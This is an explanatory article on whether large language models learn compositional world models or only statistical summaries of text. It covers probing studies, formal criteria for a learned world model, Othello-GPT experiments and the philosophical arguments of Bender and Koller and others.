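# Compositional world models and statistical summaries of text: what the distinction means and how it has been tested in AI systems

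## The difference between storing word patterns and storing a structured model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of the state of some part of the world, often with rules for how that state changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs. A statistical summary of text records which words or symbols tend to occur together or follow one another, without separately representing what they describe. A world model is compositional if its parts and relations keep their meaning when recombined, so that the system can handle new combinations without further learning. Researchers disagree about which description fits large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

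Developers train these networks to predict the next token, which is a word, word piece or symbol. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's connection strengths to make the actual next token more probable. Modern models are trained on trillions of tokens, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* While processing an input, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anything it represents about the current situation must be in those numbers.

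The state of a situation is the set of facts that determines what can happen next, such as the position of every piece on a board. The training score depends only on the predicted token, so a network that works out the state of a story scores the same as one that gets the token right some other way, though the two may differ later. A case is in distribution when it resembles the training data, and out of distribution when it differs in some stated respect, such as by placing familiar objects where no training text placed them.

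### Twenty objects, ten boxes, ten rooms

Suppose that twenty objects each lie in one of ten boxes, and that each box stands in one of ten rooms. The objects allow 10^20 placements and the boxes 10^10, which makes 10^30 arrangements. No training set could cover them: if every token in a set of ten trillion described a different arrangement, the set would reach one arrangement in 10^17. Yet thirty facts describe any arrangement completely. Twenty have the form "the key is in box 4" and ten have the form "box 4 is in the kitchen". One rule does the rest: whatever is in a box is in the room where the box stands. (No shorter code would do in general. Picking out one of 10^30 equally likely arrangements takes about 100 bits of information, and thirty choices among ten options carry exactly that much.)

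Suppose the text now says, in one sentence, that someone carried box 4 from the kitchen to the study. A system that stores the facts and the rule changes one fact, the location of box 4. It can then work out that the key and everything else in box 4 are in the study, and that the contents of the other nine boxes have not moved. It can also work out where the key would be if box 4 had gone to the attic instead.

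A system that only counts how often each pair of words has shared a sentence can learn that "key" goes with "box 4" and "saucepan" with "kitchen". If enough sentences mentioned the key and the kitchen together, it can also tell which room the key was in before box 4 was moved to the study. After the move, "key" and "study" have still never shared a sentence, so the counts still favour the kitchen. Giving recent sentences more weight corrects the answer about the box, because "box 4" and "study" now share a sentence, but the answer about the key remains wrong. A designer could let the system chain its associations from "key" to "box 4" to "study", but if the chain follows only containment links and drops outdated ones, the system is applying the rule that an object is wherever its container is.

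A table that lists the room of each object is easier to mistake for a structured model. Its twenty entries give the right answer to every question about rooms until a box moves. Some entries then need to change, but the table doesn't show which ones.

Researchers run smaller versions of this puzzle on real models. In one, the model reads what seven boxes contain, then reads up to twelve operations that change the contents, and then states what each box holds. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports results for untouched boxes separately, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description, so only the boxes whose contents changed test tracking.

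*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and language models on short stories about objects that characters carry from place to place. People chose the right final location 79% of the time, with 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer. Models reached the human level at 410 million parameters (connection strengths), which is tiny by current standards, and two models with about 70 billion were close to perfect. The result held when the stories used invented words for the objects, so stored associations between particular objects and places cannot explain it.

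In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of older open models doing the seven-box task. They trained probes, which are simple functions that read a chosen fact from a network's activations. At the end of the text, probes for the contents of the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time in one 13-billion-parameter model, while probes for the location of every object mentioned stayed below 30%. The model apparently doesn't keep a running record of where everything is, and instead gathers the relevant mentions when it reaches the question. It also handles removal crudely, by attaching a tag that suppresses the removed object in every box rather than just one. Tang and colleagues predicted errors from this behavior and then found them. This mechanism does more than count word pairs, since it ties objects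 to boxes, but it falls well short of a structured model.

The distinction matters in practice because two systems can agree on every familiar case and differ on new ones. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes an image classifier that did well at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It had partly learned that photographs containing a ruler tend to show malignant lesions, as they did in the training data. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Tests on data like the training data would not have revealed either fault.

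### Three questions that the contrast runs together

Setting "compositional world models" against "statistical summaries" mixes up three questions, and a system can come out differently on each.

One question is whether the stored material corresponds to how things are arranged or only to which words occur together. The two are hard to separate because the way things are arranged affects which words occur together. Neighbouring towns, for example, share a language, a climate and institutions, so texts about them use similar words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much geographic information these word patterns contain, using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers summarising the words it occurs with. Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in each place name and fitted a linear function to predict the place's coordinates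 from the average. On places left out of the fitting, the function accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude.

The activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, accounted for 87%, and earlier researchers had described such results as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations should also improve. Even Llama-2 ordered places within countries poorly. These results support the conclusion that reading coordinates out of a network cannot by itself show that the network has a world model. Barenholtz does not infer that language models lack world models.

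Representations differ in which questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a scale for this from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows tomorrow's positions. A simulator that includes gravity can also show how the Earth would orbit a heavier Sun. On this scale, the thirty facts about boxes are a map, and the facts together with a way of updating them are something like an orrery. Neither is enough to predict what happens to a vase when someone drops its box down the stairs.

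Whether a representation consists of recombinable parts or an entangled whole is a separate question, because a system may represent a situation correctly in a form that is hard to reuse. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other from conventional training to reproduce that picture. Drawing each neuron's behaviour as an image showed that the networks' internals differed drastically. The evolved network built the skull from orderly, reusable components.

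Kumar and colleagues describe the conventionally trained network as fractured, meaning that one concept is split into disconnected copies, and entangled, meaning that things that should vary independently affect one another. They illustrate entanglement with an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. They compare a fractured network to code in which a programmer has pasted the same logic into many files. In the boxes example, a fractured system might use one mechanism for containment in stories about kitchens and another in stories about offices. It would answer correctly in both settings but could fail in a story set on a ship.

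Large language models may have this flaw, but that is a hypothesis, since the direct evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), starts from the same hypothesis and adds a training signal meant to push networks towards the orderly form. The worry about reusable parts is much older. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that the neural networks of the time did not guarantee this ability.

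Structure is explicit or implicit depending on where it is stored and how people find it. Explicit structure is a separate, readable component, such as a database. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, had a handcrafted world of blocks and could answer whether a pyramid can support a block. Implicit structure is stored somewhere in a trained network, and researchers have to discover it, as they did with the board positions inside Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of game moves. Neither form guarantees quality, since a readable database may contain only word counts and a network may use a rule that nobody has found yet.

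### Structure learned from statistics

A model can be both statistical and structured, although people often treat the two as opposites in this debate. Every trained network learns from statistics, and what it learns depends on which regularities those statistics contain and how the network represents them.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) examines words about time and place. How often two such words occur together depends mostly on how far apart the times or places are. The paper proves that this regularity alone makes word embeddings arrange cyclic times, such as the months, in a circle and places on a curved sheet resembling a map. The proof covers only word embeddings, but the same shapes appear in larger language models. Co-occurrence counts can therefore yield a representation that reflects some of the world's layout, because that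 layout shaped the text. Researchers who find such a map inside a network have found real structure, but co-occurrence alone is enough to produce it.

A structured model can also include probabilities. If the key is in box 4 with probability 0.8, and box 4 is independently in the study with probability 0.9, then by the containment rule the key is in the study with probability at least 0.72 (more if other boxes in the study might hold it). *How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) presents a theory of human learning that combines structure and probability in this way. It defines probabilities over graphs, grammars and programs instead of over bare lists of associations.

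Assuming a structure reduces the number of models a learner has to consider. For example, there are roughly 10^46 possible diagrams of which of sixteen medical conditions cause which others. If the learner assumes that some conditions are diseases, the rest are symptoms, and causes run only from diseases to symptoms, about 10^23 diagrams remain. Knowing which conditions are the diseases cuts the number to about 10^18. The learner then has far less to work out from the data, provided that the assumption is true.

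### Where the dispute comes from and who presses each side

The idea of an inner model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, which it uses to try out alternatives before acting. Such a model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations so that the result rises and falls as the tide does. The machine shares what Craik called the "relation-structure" of the tide. Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand, including SHRDLU's model of a world of blocks, but these models did not scale to realistic settings. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given them up by the late 1980s, declaring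 that "the world is its own best model".

Deep learning revived the question. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasted pattern recognition, which treats prediction as primary, with model-building, which aims to explain and plan. Its test case was the Atari game Frostbite. A well-known network of the time played the game for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional reached after about two hours of practice. Later versions nearly matched the professional's score, but also after a great deal of play. The stronger argument concerned new goals. A person asked to get the lowest possible score, or to finish each level at the last possible moment, can try at once, whereas the network would need retraining. Lake and colleagues expected future neural networks to have more structure, whether built in or learned, and did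 not claim that such networks are incapable of model-building.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model's output is not based on any "model of the world", because the training data contain only the form of language and not its meaning. Older n-gram models predict each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. Newer networks take in far more text and produce paragraphs that seem coherent, but Bender and colleagues held that the same limit applies to them. They called such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together word sequences according to how they tend to combine. Their argument is mainly about what the training data contain, so it depends on the premise that form carries too little information about the world to build a model from.

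Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, denies that premise. Mitchell quotes him as saying that text is "a projection of the world" and reports his view that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed, usable model of that world. By contrast, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whom Mitchell also cites, attributes the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from memorised data. Language researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey that asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

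Mitchell concluded in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that, as of February 2025, there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. Mitchell thought the models might rely on "bags of heuristics", very large collections of local rules that are each right in some cases. This judgement predates the 2026 work on tracking objects in stories, but good tracking would not by itself overturn it. Mitchell already considered such tracking similar to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and was looking for something closer to a simulator.

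Positions have shifted since then. Brenden Lake, whose Frostbite argument had supported built-in structure, joined Griffiths and colleagues in 2025 in arguing that modern networks now show much of the compositionality once thought to require explicit symbols, and that the gap is "smaller than ever before". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at the company AMI, calls large language models a dead end. In October 2026 LeCun granted that word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but maintained that most of the physical world is much less predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

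Some of this disagreement is about the term "world model" itself. Mitchell has remarked that it now stands for whatever current AI systems lack, as 蒋 reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes formal definitions, on the ground that the dispute is about how systems work and whether their performance will carry over to new cases.

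## Conditions for saying that a network has a world model

The thirty facts about keys, boxes and rooms are easy to recognise as a model because someone wrote them down. A trained network contains only numbers, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a pattern in its activations counts as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes such a rule as a set of equations. It starts with a weak requirement and adds conditions that exclude trivial ways of meeting it.

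### The basic equation

Let W be a world, which could be a living room or the set of all Othello positions. An observation process α turns a state of the world into data X, such as a camera image. The network turns the data into an output Y, and its computation can be cut at an intermediate layer. The part before the cut, f₁, turns the data into activations Z, and the part after it, f₂, turns the activations into the output:

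W → X → Z → Y

A world model M is a simplified description of W. For a robot vacuum cleaner steered by a camera, W is the real room and M might be the robot's position on a floor plan. A function φ₁ gives the correct description of each state of the world, and a function g reads a description from the activations. The activations contain the model if, for every state w,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

When the first part of the network processes a photograph of the room, the position read from its activations should match the position a person would find with a tape measure.

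Without restrictions on g and φ₁, any network could satisfy the equation, because one could pick an arbitrary g and define φ₁ as its output. A very powerful g might also compute the robot's position itself from pixels that the network had merely passed along. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions or the values of single neurons. For φ₁, where the world has no mathematical definition, they accept descriptions that people can easily understand, and they concede that this is vague.

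The match need only be approximate, and how close it should be is a matter of judgement. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes probes that read the contents of beakers from a language model's activations after a series of pourings. The probes were correct about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that the contents never changed. Li and colleagues would count a partial match like this as evidence of a world model that explains some of the network's behaviour, with heuristics possibly explaining the rest.

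### Models that come free with the input or the output

Li and colleagues' worked example is the "sentiment neuron". For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character). One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Here W is the world of reviewers and their moods, X is the text, M is the reviewer's mood, φ₁ is a human reader's judgement of it, and g reads off the value of that one unit.

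The model also has to be *learned*, meaning that no function as simple as g can read M directly from the input. Otherwise, we learn nothing about what the network has done by finding M in its activations. The sentiment neuron meets this condition if the input is raw bytes, since no single byte indicates the mood of a review. But a classifier working from words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, so if the input had been phrase counts, a weighted sum of them would have done nearly as well as the neuron. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using common phrases beat the whole network, 95.64% to 95.22%. Radford and colleagues' network found the feature without being given labels, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it tracks moods rather than phrases. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2,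 an early OpenAI language model, that seems to respond to "however" when it follows something negative, which hints at finer processing.

Physical systems give a cleaner example of a model that comes free with the data. A pendulum making small swings has a state of two numbers, position and velocity. Suppose that a network sees only the position x, at regular intervals Δ, and that a linear probe then finds the velocity in its activations. The network seems to have inferred a hidden quantity. But if the pendulum has angular frequency ω, its current velocity is

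v = ω (x_now cos ωΔ − x_previous) / sin ωΔ

The velocity is a weighted sum of the last two readings (for any interval Δ at which sin ωΔ is not zero). A linear probe on the raw input would therefore find it too, so the model is not learned.

The mathematician Floris Takens proved a much more general result about systems observed through a single number recorded at each step. If the system's state has n dimensions, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smoothly deformed copy of the full state, so different states always produce different windows. For a three-dimensional system, seven readings are enough. *Applications of Machine Learning to Modelling and Analysing Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports that Uribarri and Mindlin found such copies in the hidden states of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. This finding alone doesn't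 show that the networks learned a model, because their input already contained a copy.

But the theorem doesn't make every such finding trivial. A linear function may be unable to read the original state from the deformed copy, in which case a network has to transform the copy before a linear function can read the state. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024) also notes that the theorem doesn't cover noisy observations, so recovering the state from them requires more than the theorem provides.

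A network can also contain a model simply because its output requires one. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable must represent sentiment somewhere near its final layer, because sentiment is what it is trained to output. Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* if no simple function can read the model M from the output Y. (Other researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) The sentiment neuron plausibly meets this condition, because its network outputs only probabilities for the next byte.

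### Whether the network uses the model

A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores, so Li and colleagues add a *causal* condition. In its strict form, M determines the entire output. They expect this only in artificial tasks, such as a network that does modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). The weaker form concerns some aspect A of the output. If h measures that aspect and φ₂ predicts it from the model, then

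h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

They also require the aspect to vary, since a constant would satisfy the equation trivially.

Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment unit while the network generated text. The network wrote favourable reviews when the unit was set to +1 and unfavourable ones, with an occasional positive sentence, when it was set to −1. The unit influences the sentiment of the text without determining the next character, so the model is causal but incomplete.

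Fixing the unit matters because the equation can hold on ordinary inputs by coincidence. Suppose a layer stores the mood twice, in two groups of neurons, and the later layers read only one of them. A probe on the unread group would predict the mood of the output correctly on every real review. The equation would fail only when someone set that group to a value that the text had not produced. Li and colleagues therefore suggest checking the equation on activations that no real input generates.

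The causal condition also bears on a question Melanie Mitchell raises in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them, so what uses the model inside a network? In these equations, the later layers (f₂) have that role, and an intervention tests whether they use M.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) describe experiments that bear on both the learned and the causal conditions. They trained identical networks on different worlds, including variants of Othello. In standard Othello, a player must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The variants relaxed the placement rule, removed the colour changes, or did both. Another world, Rayworld, has two moving discs that the network sees only as a one-dimensional strip of pixels.

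For each world, the researchers fitted linear probes to the raw input and to the trained network's activations. In the table, a probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than a fixed guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers then changed the activations along the directions the probe had found, to represent a change in a disc's colour or position. An edit score of −1 means the network's prediction still fits the original situation, and +1 means it fits the edited one.

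| World | Probe on raw input | Probe on network | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Othello, easier placement | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Othello, easier placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Othello, standard placement, no colour changes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 |

Under standard rules, training adds something that the raw moves lack, and the edits work. With standard placement and no colour changes, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe reads the board perfectly even from an untrained network, but no edit works. Judged only by the probe on the trained network, this variant would rank as the best world model in the table.

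Rayworld is harder to classify because the verdict depends on which probes count as simple. With linear probes, the network seems to have learned the discs' positions and velocities. But with a small nonlinear probe, an untrained network scores within 0.03 of the trained one. Li and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and suggest using a random network as a control.

The failed edits in Rayworld are ambiguous too. Brodjian and colleagues also trained the reverse of a probe, a function from the discs' state to a full set of activations. Writing those activations into the network raised the edit score to +0.59, so the prediction can be controlled even though edits along a probe's direction failed. But a successful edit of this kind doesn't show that the network computes with the quantity the researchers had in mind. Their analysis suggests that the function writes a rough draft of the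 next image, and that the network may never form a separate representation of where the discs are.

Finally, a model may be *local*, holding for only part of W. The language model in the beaker experiments had been tuned on descriptions of that small world, and there was no evidence that the same representation mattered for other text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

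### Actions and recombinable parts

These conditions concern only states, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. Many researchers consider those effects central. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats predicting the next state from the current state and an action as the core of a world model. In this usage, "world model" refers to the whole network, which Li and colleagues point out need not contain an M at all. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a similar split between models for understanding the present and models for predicting the future. Results about world models in one sense may provide little evidence about world models in the other.

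Actions could be added to the equations. For each action a, there would have to be a simple update T on descriptions such that

φ₁(a(w)) = T(φ₁(w))

For the network to have a world model of the house, moving box 4 to the study and then describing the house would have to give the same result as describing the house first and then changing the entry for box 4 to "study". The network would also have to make that change in its activations.

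Li and colleagues say their criteria pick out a map on Andreas's scale, which rises from look-up tables through maps and orreries to simulators. Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree that depends on which questions the model can answer and how much work the user must do. A user would have to take an orrery apart and rebuild it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A full physical simulation can handle the swap, but it requires much more computation and setup. In August 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries, and somewhat higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

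Andreas gives an example of a failure at the lower end. Researchers can edit a language model's activations so that it names Sundar Pichai as the chief executive of Apple, but the edit doesn't change the model's representation of Google, which Pichai runs. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

The criteria also don't require M to have parts. It can be a single number, as with the sentiment neuron, or a representation that mixes all the facts together. Compositionality would add the testable condition that M divides into parts m₁, …, m_k, such as the location of each object and each box. A probe for one part, fitted on some combinations, should still read that part correctly in combinations held out of both the fitting and the network's training. Replacing one part should change the output as the rules require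 for the new combination, even if that combination never occurred in training, and should leave unrelated answers unchanged. For example, moving box 4 to the study should change the answer about the key but not the answer about a saucepan in box 7.

Brodjian and colleagues' Othello edits come close to this test. Changing the colour of one disc can produce a board that no legal game could reach, so the board cannot have appeared in training. Under standard rules, the edits worked on such boards as well as on reachable ones. Under the easier placement rule, even the most successful method scored only +0.61 on unreachable boards, against +0.78 on reachable ones. So the standard network's representations of discs keep their meaning in at least some impossible arrangements.

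These edits don't show whether the network applies one rule about enclosing discs everywhere on the board or many local rules. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) argue for the stricter condition that a useful world model must capture the properties of entities and how they interact with one another and with their environment.

### Judging by behaviour alone

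*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead ignores a model's internals and defines success by its outputs, for worlds that a finite list of states and fixed transition rules can describe. Li and colleagues object that a programmer could store every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe alongside the board it leads to, and the program would then predict boards perfectly by looking them up. They think it unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game.

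Their conditions do exclude it. The program's intermediate state is a row number, and if the rows are in arbitrary order, no simple function turns that number into a board. The board appears only in the output, because the task requires it there.

The example is less of a problem for larger worlds. A table of all 255,168 possible tic-tac-toe games fits easily on a phone, but no table could hold the 10^30 arrangements of objects, boxes and rooms. A system that answered correctly across a large random sample of those arrangements would have to be using some shorter description, whatever its internals looked like. Behavioural tests can also detect a good representation that nobody thought to probe for, but they cover only the cases that someone tries.

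### Whether a world model amounts to understanding

A network might meet every condition and still not understand its world as a person does. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue this in *Beyond World Models*, where they take a world model to be a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

One of their cases is Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. One domino, which falls only if the machine finds a divisor, stays upright. A model that tracks every domino can explain this by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't included in a description of the dominoes' positions.

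Another case is Don Zagier's short proof that every prime leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof uses all triples of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs the first two and leaves the last unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2². The general proof uses a second pairing to show that the number of triples is always odd, so the swap always leaves at least one triple unpaired. Mathematicians can check each step easily and still wonder why anyone would have thought of that set or that pairing. Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking the logical state from line to line amounts to checking the proof without understanding it.

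Their remaining case comes from Karl Popper. Someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. According to Popper, that person doesn't understand the theory.

One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can be arbitrarily abstract, no failure could count against the world-model view. A referee of their paper called this circular, because the paper defines world models narrowly and then faults them for what the definition leaves out.

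The referee's argument is stronger, at least in the domino case. Suppose a network learns to predict which domino will fall next in a machine that tests whether a number is prime. Researchers could probe the network for primality early in the run, before the dominoes show the result, using numbers that were not used to fit the probe. They could then edit that representation and check whether the network's later predictions switch to the other outcome. Either test could fail, so the view can be falsifiable even if the state is abstract.

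The examples of the proof and the atom are harder to answer in this way. The missing abilities there are grasping which step of the proof matters and what problem the theory of the atom solves, and another referee noted that it isn't clear how anyone would measure them. Gupta and Pruthi also decline to define understanding, which makes their own claim hard to test.

Their target may also be narrower than they suggest. Of the researchers they quote, Andrew Ng comes closest to inferring understanding from a world model. He cites Othello-GPT, but says only that language models understand the world "to some extent". Othello-GPT still illustrates their point. Its best-known version was trained on games of random legal moves, and tracking every disc on the board helps predict those moves, while representing why a good player wants the corners does not.

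## Arguments and theorems on whether prediction produces a world model

Tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict legal moves, because the discs determine which moves are legal. Researchers have tried to work out by argument whether tracking the world would similarly help a language model predict ordinary text. Skeptics point to the information that text leaves out, while proponents argue from what good prediction requires.

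### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between an expression and the intent it conveys, and intents concern things outside language.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict the second islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies to the first islander itself. It handles small talk well. When the islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough answer, and the octopus sends it because it followed similar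 messages in the past. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

The argument combines a definition (meaning links words to something other than words), a stipulation (the octopus sees only words) and a claim that words alone carry too little information to recover the link. Most of the dispute is about the last claim. Bender and Koller say that more messages would not help, because people keep saying new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That assumes memorising pairs is the only alternative to learning meaning. An octopus that had worked out a few facts and a rule, as in the boxes example, could answer questions nobody had asked before.

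In a second thought experiment, someone trains a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any examples of what the programs do when they run, and then asks it to run one. Bender and Koller consider the request absurd, since the code does not include instructions for executing it. They accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from the unit tests in real code, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. But they count this as partial grounding, and they think a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests.

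### What a learner can recover from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the point about unit tests. The learner in the paper can get a correct answer to any query about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is meant to be more information than any real text could provide. It succeeds if it can represent each expression so that, for any context, the representations are enough to determine which expressions have the same value.

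In some languages every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. For these, Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each equals the target expression, and stops at the first yes. The position of that string in the list becomes the representation, so "4" and "2+2" receive the same number. (The number doesn't indicate what four is, only which expressions agree with it.)

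The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with a secret constant m that is either a whole number or infinity. A program checks whether some number n is less than m and prints the result. Suppose that m is infinite and the learner stops after testing values of n up to 1,000. Every test prints "True". The results would be the same if m were 1,001, but in that language a program with n = 2,000 prints "False". Since the learner sees the same results in both cases, it reaches the same conclusion about both languages and is wrong about at least one of them.

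The proof requires the learner, after finitely many questions, to make no errors on programs that can contain arbitrarily large numbers. If n can't exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which m might lie. In the unbounded case, a learner that could watch the programs run would fail in the same way, because it would get the same yes-or-no answers. The theorem is therefore closer to a statement about induction from finite evidence than to a demonstration that text lacks something other evidence supplies. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. The later *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) reaches a positive result for a different relation, entailment.

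### Text as a trace of the world

The main reply to the octopus argument is that the messages on the cable depend on the world, because people wrote them about coconuts, ropes and weather, and how those things behave affects what people write. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore accept that a training corpus gives a model an indirect causal link to the world. They add that this link isn't enough. An internal state represents something in the world only if training selected it for carrying information about that thing, and it is not obvious that training on word prediction selects states in this way.

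Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran an experiment similar to the Java case. They trained a network to predict the text of programs that steer a robot-like agent around a grid. Each program followed a few examples of its starting and finishing grids, but the text never showed the grids in between. A probe could still read these intermediate grids from the network's activations, and its accuracy increased as training went on. Bender and Koller could answer that the examples provide partial grounding, though ordinary text also contains a lot of comparable material, such as recipes that end with a description of the dish.

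According to other replies, a model's words can have meaning even if it has no world model. In Saul Kripke's theory of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the man, and a speaker can use the name to refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him. Some philosophers think language models could join such chains. If they are right, a program that strings words together by frequency might also refer to Aristotle, so this reply doesn't help determine what a program represents.

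The octopus in Bender and Koller's argument could learn a good deal about how things in the world relate to each other without knowing which objects the words refer to. It might work out that the rope is in the hut and that a cut rope no longer holds a load, and still be unable to pick a rope out of a pile of objects. Bender and Koller's argument is most convincing about this inability to connect words to objects, but a world model needs only the relations.

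A better objection to learning structure from text is that different situations can produce the same words. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe text as a lossy observation of an underlying state. If nobody writes down which shelf the key is on, no amount of text will reveal it. They conclude that text alone does not determine the world's dynamics, and that a learner also needs a bias towards some explanations over others. This limits how much of the world a model could capture, but leaves open how much structure the text does determine. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts and colleagues similarly left the whole dispute open, writing that models trained on text might never understand language but that nobody had a definitive reason to rule out their doing so.

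### Why good prediction requires a belief about hidden states

In a hypothetical example, a shopkeeper is in either a good or a bad mood each day. The mood stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. On good days the shopkeeper writes "fine" in a diary with probability 0.8 and "dull" with probability 0.2, and on bad days the probabilities are reversed. A reader sees only the diary and tries to predict the next word.

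If p is the probability that today's mood is good, then after reading "fine" the reader should revise it to

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.5, this gives 0.8. The mood may change overnight, so the probability of a good mood tomorrow is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance that tomorrow's word is "fine" is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

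| Diary so far | Chance that the next day's mood is good | Chance that the next word is "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| fine | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| fine, fine | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| fine, dull | 0.433 | 0.460 |
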